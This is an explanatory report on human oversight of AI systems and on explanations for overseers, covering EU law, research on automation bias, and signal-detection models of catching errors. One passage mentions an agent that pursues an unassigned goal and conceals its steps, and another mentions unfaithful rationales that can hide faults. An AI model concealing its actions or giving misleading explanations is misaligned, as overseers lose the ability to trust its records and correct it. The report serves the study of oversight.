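# Human oversight of AI and explanations written for people: how far they help to prevent, detect and recover from harm

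## What do human oversight and explanation mean for AI systems?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and stepping in to make harm less likely or less severe. The people who do this work need a way to tell when to step in, and developers often give them explanations to help. An explanation is human-readable information about why or how a system produced an output or took an action. Oversight and explanation both apply to predictive models, language models that write text, and AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and change files, accounts or other systems.

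*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates human oversight with a hospital's AI tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. The tool marks suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and moves worrying scans up the queue. A radiologist reads the images, accepts or ignores the flags, and signs the report. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance. A missed bleed can delay a referral to neurosurgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

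Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because the activity must be deliberate, an organisation has to appoint overseers and train them. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues therefore exclude patients who use a mental health chatbot in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the 2025 seminar where the framework began. Yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users do much of the checking of commercial chatbots, because providers disclose that the system can make mistakes and recommend that people check the answers. These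 users do part of an overseer's work, although nobody has appointed or trained them for it and they lack an overseer's authority.

The framework separates the task from its oversight. The task is reading the scan, which involves the AI tool, the radiologist and the hospital's clinical protocols. Oversight has its own aim (catching diagnostic errors and faults in the workflow), software (audit records, warnings of a possible misdiagnosis), staff and time. Because the framework separates roles, one person can have both. The radiologist uses the tool to reach a diagnosis and also watches it for mistakes.

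Oversight is a loop of four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Suppose the tool marks a harmless calcification as blood. The radiologist notices the discrepancy, judges that the error could hurt this patient, decides to override the output and changes the report. Leaving the output alone would also have been a decision. The process is a loop because her action changes what she and her colleagues see next.

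The same steps recur in three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as the radiologist does.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases. Senior clinicians and developers may find that the tool does worse on one group of patients, and respond by retraining it, redesigning its interface or restricting its use.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, through people such as hospital compliance officers and medical-device regulators.

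Information has to pass between the layers of oversight. A bias against one group of patients may not be visible in any single scan, and if a radiologist overrides the tool ten times in a week without reporting the overrides, the safety officer has no record of them to check for a pattern.

### Oversight, control and approval

Manheim and Homewood (2025) define oversight more narrowly in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, by separating it from control. Control operates before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them or give firms an incentive to avoid future ones. A fixed dose range on an infusion pump is control, while an appeal to a human against an automated decision is oversight. Some oversight does have a preventive aim, such as red-teaming, in which testers try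 to make a system fail before release, or an alarm that alerts a person to an anomaly, but neither prevents anything until someone applies a control. The classification also depends on what counts as part of the system. A quality inspector at the end of an automated production line oversees the system if it consists only of the line, but is a component of it if it is defined to include her.

The narrower usage is useful in practice because it stops an organisation from presenting an annual audit as though it could halt an accident. But it also splits one person's work into two categories. A radiologist who corrects a report while the patient waits would be exercising oversight when she notices the fault and control when she fixes it. Below, human oversight is used in the wider sense of Gaube and colleagues, which covers both noticing a problem and acting on it, at the time or later. An intervention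 is any action an overseer takes on the system or its output, such as overriding, stopping, escalating or repairing.

The distinction between preventing, detecting and recovering from harm still applies when we use these terms. The radiologist prevents harm when she removes a false finding before anyone acts on it. Auditors detect harm when they discover that the tool has been missing small bleeds since a software update. The hospital recovers when it recalls those patients, corrects their records and suspends the tool. The value of late detection depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. Manheim and Homewood cite banks, which stop some fraud as it happens and find other fraud in time to reverse the payment. Nobody can reverse an untreated haemorrhage in that way. Recovery also depends on detection, so a log of past decisions helps little if an auditor cannot work out from it what went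 wrong.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop" from one "on the loop" by their causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs by default but they can prevent, change or override the result. The paper defines an overseer as a person on the loop whom the organisation has prepared and put in a position to reduce risk substantially. By these definitions, a clerk who must click "approve" on every output, and does so as a matter of routine, is in the loop but is not an overseer.

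By this test, the radiologist is in both positions. No report goes out without her signature, but the tool flags and reorders scans whether or not she does anything. Baum and Laux regard this double role as a design problem because taking part in the work keeps her familiar with it but may reduce the critical distance that oversight needs. An independent reviewer at a higher layer can restore some of that distance. Baum and Laux's point about routine clicking seems right, but a person whose task is to judge an AI agent's proposed action, and to refuse it if it looks harmful, is doing what most people would call oversight, so this report counts that work as oversight too.

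Baum and Laux also sort corrective roles by when the person acts. A person may watch a process live or review it later. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) did the latter, reading logs of students' conversations with an AI and giving feedback on its answers. A person may also set limits in advance and revise them with experience. For example, emergency braking in a self-driving car happens too fast for anyone to correct, but someone can adjust how sensitive the brakes are.

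### What an overseer needs

Appointing someone to oversee an AI system does not ensure that she will be effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can change the outcome. A worker beside a factory robot might need a stop button, and if the button is broken, the worker has only a "pseudo-option". For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the fault. Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it, though this does not require perfect knowledge. Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and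 carry it through. Lack of sleep can take this ability away, as can an uneventful job such as watching a fleet of self-driving cars. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of an admissions system who meets the other three conditions but makes matters worse by overriding the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

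According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible one with the right intentions. An overseer without real power or adequate knowledge is therefore neither effective nor responsible for the harm she failed to stop, which is a problem for organisations that appoint overseers mainly to have somebody to blame. The definition can help an organisation find weaknesses in its oversight, but, as they acknowledge, words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" leave open how much power or knowledge is enough in a given hospital or factory.

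Explanations contribute to the second condition, epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, from intervention options to time pressure, and their table links the system's understandability only to epistemic access. An accurate and clear explanation can therefore still change nothing, for instance if the overseer avoids overriding the system because she would have to file a report each time.

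Overseers do ask for this kind of knowledge. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of student tests. There were two exercises with 41 answers each, which left about 15 seconds per answer. Participants had a sample solution to compare against, and many went through the tests one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as working out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and using them to find points it had awarded unjustly. Four needs emerged from the discussions, including insight into what the AI can do and how it decides. Workshops this small can show what overseers want, but not whether they would catch more errors if they had it.

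### Accidents and attacks

An overseer has to look for different things depending on whether harm is unintended or caused by an attack. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental corruption. But an intelligent attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so detecting tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key.

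The analogy also applies to oversight. If the tool misreads an image that is blurred because the patient moved in the scanner, that is a safety failure. Similar blurred images will probably cause similar errors, which an audit can detect. It is a security failure if someone tampers with the image so that the tool misses the bleed. The attacker can choose the case and adapt to whatever checks the hospital introduces. Gaube and colleagues warn that attackers may also target the oversight arrangements themselves. Explanations also carry a risk here that they do not carry with accidents. Lin and colleagues note that transparency which helps developers find faults might also reveal a model's vulnerabilities to an attacker.

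Safety and security harms can overlap. Someone who hijacks a self-driving car breaches its security, and the crash that follows is a safety failure. Definitions also differ. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety, while *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) limits safety to the undesirable consequences of AI failures and uses security for protection against malicious outsiders. An agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it and conceals its steps fits least well into either scheme. Lin and colleagues would class misaligned objectives as a safety problem, because no human attacker is involved. But to the overseer, the situation looks much like an attack, because she can no longer assume that the record in front of her is accurate.

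A security analyst who decides which of an AI detector's alerts to act on is overseeing that detector, just as the radiologist oversees the scan tool.

### Kinds of explanation

Gaube and colleagues say that features such as heatmaps and boxes drawn on the scan should help a radiologist spot a wrong output, but that misleading heatmaps are one way this help can fail. Heatmaps are one of several kinds of explanation, which the invented examples below illustrate.

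| Kind | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | A model simple enough for a person to follow from input to output | A scoring sheet adds two points for a head injury and three for blood thinners, and recommends a scan at four or more. |
| Feature attribution | A score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output | A heatmap colours the patch of the scan that raised the bleeding score most. |
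| Counterfactual explanation | A change to the input that would have changed the output | Without the bright area behind the left temple, the tool would have rated the scan normal. |
| Similar example | Earlier cases that the system treats as close to the present one | The screen shows three past scans with confirmed bleeds that resemble this one. |
| Written rationale | Text that gives reasons for an output | A note under the flag reads: "Crescent-shaped bright area along the skull, typical of a subdural bleed." |
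| Chain of thought | The text a language model writes while working towards an answer | Before it gives a drug dose, a model writes down the patient's weight and multiplies it by the dose per kilogram. |
| Action trace | A readable record of an agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons | A log shows that a scheduling agent searched for a free slot, found none and cancelled another patient's appointment. |
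| Description of a model's internals | An account of what parts inside the model represent or do | Researchers find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a scan contains a metal implant. |

The table leaves out a bare probability of bleeding because it gives the radiologist a degree of confidence but no reason for it. The probability may well help her more than some of the explanations do.

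These kinds of explanation differ in how closely they connect to what the system did. A readable model is its own explanation. A feature attribution, produced by a method such as LIME or SHAP, is a calculation about a model that is too complicated to read, and its usefulness depends on the method. A written rationale is further output from the system, and the process that generated it may have little to do with how the system reached its answer. An action trace combines tool calls, which software can record independently of the agent, with stated reasons, which the agent writes itself. A reviewer of an agent's past work needs a record of its actions, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, and a list of predictions is not enough.

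### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms for this difference. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Either property can occur without the other. Suppose the scan tool has learned to associate bleeding with a label that the emergency department's scanner prints in the corner of each image. A heatmap that highlights the label would be faithful. It would be implausible as a medical reason, but useful to the radiologist because it reveals the fault. A fluent note about a crescent-shaped bright area would be plausible, but it would hide the fault.

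Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from explanations people have written. It is trained to imitate those explanations, so its output tends to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. An overseer has less reason to check a bad explanation if it looks plausible.

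Faithfulness also differs from correctness, a distinction that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) draws using a definition from the researcher Camburu. An explanation can give a medically sound argument for why a scan shows bleeding even if the model did not rely on that argument. The radiologist might want either a sound argument or a faithful account of what the model relied on, but only the faithful account can reveal that the tool was right for a bad reason and may fail on the next patient.

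The two properties require different evidence. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), researchers can score plausibility by comparing the words a model picks out with those that human annotators highlighted. Free-text explanations have no such reference answers, so one proposal is to test whether people can use them to predict the model's behaviour on other inputs.

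There is a little evidence that explanations' faithfulness and plausibility go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them on two datasets, with larger models generally writing better explanations. The study used a language model, GPT-4o, instead of people to judge plausibility, and the paper urges caution because the sample was small. Even a firm correlation across models would do little to help an overseer judge whether the particular explanation in front of her is faithful.

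### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. The absence of an alert also counts as an output. If a scan tool flags nothing and this reassures the radiologist, she can miss a bleed that she would have found without the tool.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. It is one cause of overreliance, though a person can also check carefully and still accept a wrong output. Sterz and colleagues stress that the tendency has a rational basis, since it makes sense to spend attention elsewhere when a system is nearly always right. A long run without bad consequences can then lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Underreliance has other causes, such as too little trust in the system or too much confidence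 in one's own judgment.

How much either error matters depends on what the organisation expects of its overseers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person relies on the AI neither too much nor too little, and the goal is for the two together to do better than either alone.

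An explanation helps people oversee an AI system only if it lowers their acceptance of wrong outputs relative to right ones. If a heatmap gives the radiologist more confidence in every flag, she will reject fewer correct flags but also accept more false ones. A heatmap that looks equally convincing for correct and false flags cannot make her more selective.

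## What does the law require of human overseers?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include tools for hiring, lending and border control. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, which uses the system, must appoint those people. For a medical scan tool, the provider would be the software company and the deployer would be the hospital.

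These duties do not apply yet. Most of them were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in an annex, including hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page marks no change to the wording of the oversight article.

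### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

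The article then lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- She must be able to understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies. A radiologist might need to know that the scan tool often misses small bleeds.
- She must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
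- She must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available.
- She must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- She must be able to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

The first three items concern what the overseer can know, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two concern her ability to intervene, which they call causal power. The list does not ensure that she is alert enough to act or wants to reduce the risk.

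The clause on automation bias requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias, not that they can resist it. A provider could perhaps satisfy it with a warning in the manual.

Article 14 addresses explanations only in its clause on interpretation, which mentions interpretation tools as an example. It does not require a heatmap or a written rationale, and it sets no standard of faithfulness for the explanations a provider supplies.

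The final clause requires a safe state because stopping a system can do harm. If someone stops a scheduling agent after it has cancelled a patient's appointment but before it has booked another, the patient is left without an appointment. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to add an exception, under which people should not interfere if doing so would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. The adopted article does not contain that exception. Laux also points out that the user's oversight of a fully automated system might consist only of pressing the stop button, which would make the requirement very weak.

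A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But the rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are obvious users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

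Laux finds no stated reason for requiring two overseers for biometric identification. He suggests the rule might guard against bad incentives, since a single careless or corrupt checker could no longer approve a match alone. If the purpose were to pool people's knowledge, he argues, the law should require a third person, because combining the judgments of only two people almost never improves them.

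### Information for deployers and competence of overseers

Article 13 deals with what the provider has to tell the deployer. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions. These cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the oversight measures that Article 14 requires. They also have to describe any technical capability to provide information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable". A provider therefore does not seem to have to offer an explanation of every output. (Affected people have a separate right to an explanation of some decisions.)

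Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not specify which qualifications are enough. Laux criticised the drafts for the same omission, although he accepted that a law covering so many kinds of AI may be unable to be more specific. In 2023 the Commission asked European standards bodies to specify measures and procedures for oversight, so technical standards may supply some of the detail.

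Overseers who are competent when appointed may also not stay that way. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that overseers maintain their competence through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them this practice. A hospital could appoint an experienced radiologist to oversee an AI tool and find some years later that she reads scans less well without it than she did when appointed.

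### The right to human intervention

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. For example, a loan applicant rejected by an automated system can ask the bank to have an employee look at the case.

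The word "solely" creates a loophole. If an employee clicks "reject" after the software recommends rejection, the bank can claim that a human made the decision. Laux cites guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be meaningful rather than a "token gesture", and must be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 14 of the AI Act avoids the loophole because it covers high-risk systems that only make recommendations as well as those that make decisions.

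### A contrast from the United States

Washington State's facial-recognition law of 2020, which Ben Green discusses in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), used language similar to Article 26's but covered only public agencies' use of facial recognition. It required state and local agencies to ensure meaningful human review when they used the technology for decisions with significant effects on people. The reviewers had to have training and the authority to change the decision. The federal AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers AI in general but is voluntary. It advises organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and leaves them to decide what those processes are.

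### Green's objection

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials keep their discretion when an algorithm advises them, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green's first objection is that the evidence shows people cannot perform the oversight these policies demand.

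His second objection is that if the oversight does not work, requiring it makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable without correcting anything. Officials and the public gain a false sense of security, while vendors and agencies can avoid accountability because a human was supposed to catch the errors. On this view, a useless safeguard can be worse than none, since an agency might not have been willing to adopt the algorithm without it.

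The argument depends on how widely the first objection holds. Laux shares Green's doubts but notes that the evidence on automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, is still in dispute. He thinks no general assessment of overseers' reliability is available, and researchers have to test particular people with particular systems. If overseers fail in some settings and succeed in others, the second objection applies only where they fail, but an agency that has never tested its overseers does not know whether it applies to them.

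To address this ignorance, Green wants institutional oversight to replace human oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposed. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. For example, a benefits office that wanted software to flag fraud might have to run an experiment to see whether its caseworkers recognise false flags, and publish the result before buying the software. The AI Act requires oversight to be effective, but Laux thought that reading a duty to run such tests into the Commission's draft would go too far.

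### Laux's institutional distrust

Laux accepts Green's institutional approach and extends it with the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's observation that democracies build distrust into their institutions. Democracies have fixed terms of office and independent courts because officials may fail or abuse their power, and these safeguards give citizens a reason to trust the system as a whole. Laux proposes treating overseers the same way, whether they take part in a decision or audit or review it later. He expects them to fail through lack of competence and wrong incentives, and offers six principles in response.

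Justification, the first principle, follows Green's demand for evidence that the oversight works. Under periodical mandates, auditors would rotate so they don't go easy on a client in the hope of repeat work. Collective decisions make it harder for one badly motivated person to decide the outcome. Limiting each institution's powers lets several bodies check one another. Justiciability and accountability mean that affected people can complain, appeal or go to court. Transparency would apply to the oversight as well as to the AI, so the public could see how overseers performed in tests and whether they used AI to do their work.

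These principles can conflict. Regular rotation, for example, gives an auditor less time to learn a complicated system. Laux expects all six principles to improve incentives, but he marks several of their effects on competence as highly uncertain and expects rotation to reduce it somewhat. Part of Green's first objection therefore still applies, because a well-motivated overseer may still be unable to recognise a wrong output. Testing addresses this problem most directly, but it works better for safety than for fairness. People can agree that deaths and injuries are bad, but they must agree on what fair hiring is before they can measure whether an overseer makes hiring fairer.

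### Twelve mistaken assumptions

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight and gives an example for each. The first two are about the technology, the next seven about how it interacts with people, and the last three about how people behave.

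| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in expected conditions. | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person. | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to detect some heart attacks. |
| Automation does not influence human judgment. | In a study of 27 radiologists, accuracy fell significantly when an AI gave wrong suggestions about mammograms. |
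| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's scores for the risk of reoffending. |
| Overseers have the authority to decide. | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that set British school grades in 2020. |
| People and machines work better together. | Boeing 737 MAX pilots hesitated or struggled to override an automatic system before two fatal crashes. |
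| Overseers have the means to override the system. | Advisers in Polish job centres had too much work and too little training to correct an algorithm that sorted job seekers. |
| Transparency and explainable AI improve oversight. | Clinicians chose worse treatments when simple explanations accompanied wrong recommendations. |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects. | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology. |
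| Overseers know what to do. | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training to interpret a tool that assessed the risk of partner violence. |
| Overseers are able to do the task. | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018. |
| Overseers have fitting intentions. | Performance targets pushed Australian officials to issue automated welfare debt notices without proper review. |

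The Polish case shows that a formal power to override may have little effect in practice. Advisers had that power, but some local managers discouraged or forbade its use because they feared scrutiny from above. A system like this could have an override button that meets Article 14 while the employer fails to give staff the real authority that Article 26 requires.

The EDPS argues that explanations usually clarify how an AI system behaves in routine cases and may not reveal where it will fail in unusual ones. They can therefore make people too confident, or make a biased model look legitimate. Its example is a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy dropped significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The same paper still recommends that systems give operators confidence scores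 and a clear rationale, but it objects to treating these as sufficient.

The EDPS chose its examples to illustrate failures, and some of the systems involved no AI. The examples show that each assumption can be false, but not how often it is. They do support the EDPS's suggestion that, where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the decisions are automated and arrange oversight accordingly. The bank could then no longer use the fact that an employee clicked "reject" as an excuse, although the EDPS states that it is not interpreting the law.

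### The hiring and lending experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice from AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the online experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants worked in human resources and banking, two fields where the AI Act will require human oversight.

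The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as job and loan applicants. The applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, which measured how well they would do a job. They also played a game in which they received a loan, invested it at a profit and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would be a good worker or borrower. For each task, they trained a "generic" model that considered gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

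In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended partly on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Both AI groups also saw explanations from LIME, a feature attribution method, shown as plus and minus signs beside each characteristic. For example, two pluses might appear next to "male" and two minuses next to "female".

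The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. Overall, 60% of the professionals themselves preferred German applicants, though Italians tended to favour Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers moved towards the generic AI's discriminatory suggestions and also overrode the fair AI to suit their own biases.

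EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Joint Research Centre, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) stresses that they were equally likely to follow fair and unfair systems. Both statements can be true if people gave little weight to either system. In that case, the overseers' failure was more in not distinguishing good advice from bad than in obeying blindly.

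We cannot tell from the experiment whether the explanations helped or hurt, because everyone who had an AI also had an explanation. But it shows that an explanation can display the fault next to a warning without making people reject the advice more often. Self-interest may be part of the reason, because choosing a better performer could earn a participant more money, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones (about 91% against 85%, although the researchers did not check this on separate data).

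A real employer or bank creates a similar pressure. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 people, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Article 14 gives them the power to do so but doesn't specify when they should.

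## Why can a person who is watching still fail to stop a harm?

An overseer can have the authority to override an AI system and still fail to stop it from doing harm, because several things have to go right before her authority matters. The fault has to leave a sign that she could see. She has to notice the sign and understand it, then decide to act, and her action has to work before the harm happens. The share of harm she averts is therefore a product of four probabilities:

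share of harm averted = P(sign is visible) × P(noticed if visible) × P(acts if noticed) × P(action works in time)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of a scan tool's harmful errors leave a visible sign. The radiologist notices 60% of those signs, acts on 80% of the ones she notices, and succeeds in time in 70% of the cases where she acts. Each step succeeds more often than not, but the product of the four rates is about 0.30, so about 70% of the harm still happens. Even if she noticed every visible sign, she would prevent only about half of the harm.

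If she noticed 70% of the visible signs instead of 60%, the share averted would rise to about 0.35. Adding ten points to any other link would help slightly less, because noticing has the lowest value of the four, but another link may be easier to improve. If the hospital's software sends the tool's findings straight to the surgeons, holding the findings until the radiologist has signed might prevent more harm than training her to spot errors.

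The links roughly match Gaube and colleagues' five preconditions for monitoring and intervention. Relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. She also has to be able and willing to act, and a suitable intervention has to be feasible at that moment. When they applied the framework to hiring, they found that responsibility could become diffuse between two designated overseers. Both might notice a problem and each leave it to the other.

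An explanation can affect all four links, though it has little influence on the last two.

| Link | How it can fail | What an explanation can change |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is visible | The tool relies on a label in the corner of the scan, and nothing on the screen reveals this. | A faithful heatmap can highlight the label. |
| She notices it | The radiologist glances at the flag between two phone calls. | It can direct her to the evidence she should check, or make a wrong flag more convincing. |
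| She acts | She doubts her own reading, or does not want to justify an override. | It can give her a reason to cite, but no authority that she lacks. |
| The action works in time | The surgeon has already acted on the finding. | It can help her choose the right correction, but reading it takes time. |

The formula treats all harms as equally serious and leaves out the harm an overseer does by overriding a correct output. That omission matters most when the system is usually right.

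### Catching errors without rejecting good outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study how human overseers detect errors in an AI system's output. Psychologists use this theory for tasks in which people must decide from uncertain evidence whether something is present, such as a faint sound or a disease.

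Wrong outputs look more suspicious to the overseer on average than correct ones, but some wrong outputs look fine and some correct ones look odd. She has to set a threshold of suspicion, called the criterion, above which she rejects an output. Her hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she rejects. If she lowers the criterion, both rates rise.

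Her sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, wherever she puts the criterion. The usual measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If an overseer's suspicion follows one bell curve for wrong outputs and another with the same spread for right outputs, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. An overseer with a d′ of 0 rejects wrong and right outputs at the same rate.

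The hit rate is the share of all wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, so it combines the first three links in the chain, not just the second. With the values above, it would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43%.

In another invented example, a tool labels 10,000 scans as "bleed" or "no bleed" and gets 200 of them wrong. When the overseer rejects a label, the software switches it to the other one. At first she rejects 60% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. After complaints about unnecessary overrides, she becomes more cautious about rejecting labels, and the rates fall to 45% and 5%.

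| | Wrong labels caught | Wrong labels passed | Right labels rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the complaints | 120 | 80 | 980 | 89.4% |
| After the complaints | 90 | 110 | 490 | 94.0% |
| No overseer | 0 | 200 | 0 | 98.0% |

Her sensitivity has hardly changed, as d′ is about 1.5 both times; she has only become more reluctant to reject. Accuracy rises by 4.6 percentage points, but 30 more errors get through. If those errors are missed bleeds, the hospital's patients are less protected from harm despite the higher accuracy.

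The last row shows that the tool alone is more accurate than the tool with either version of the overseer. Right labels outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate makes many right labels wrong. At this level of sensitivity, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy would have her catch about 8 of the 200 errors. A hospital that rewarded its overseers for accuracy alone would therefore encourage them to leave most of the tool's errors uncorrected.

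Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed error and a needless rejection. When the overseer became more cautious, the hospital avoided 490 needless rejections and missed 30 more errors, so the change was worthwhile only if a missed error does less than about 16 times as much harm as a needless rejection. For a brain haemorrhage, the ratio could easily be higher. The hospital can also reduce the harm from false alarms by sending rejected scans to a second radiologist instead of switching the label. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of her time and does not directly change the patient's diagnosis.

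How often the overseer is right when she objects also depends on the base rate, the proportion of outputs that are wrong. Before the complaints, she rejected 1,100 labels, and only 11% of them were wrong. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, 60% of her rejections would have been correct if the tool had made 2,000 errors, and about 1% if it had made only 20. The overseer therefore looks worse as the tool gets better, and colleagues who repeatedly see her objections turn out to be mistaken may press her to stop objecting.

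A manager can change an overseer's criterion with an instruction such as "if in doubt, reject", but to increase her sensitivity, the manager has to give her better information, more time or more skill. An explanation that makes every output more persuasive changes only her criterion. An explanation that raised her sensitivity (d′) from 1.5 to 2 would let her catch about 153 errors instead of 120 while still rejecting 10% of the correct labels. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations do this.

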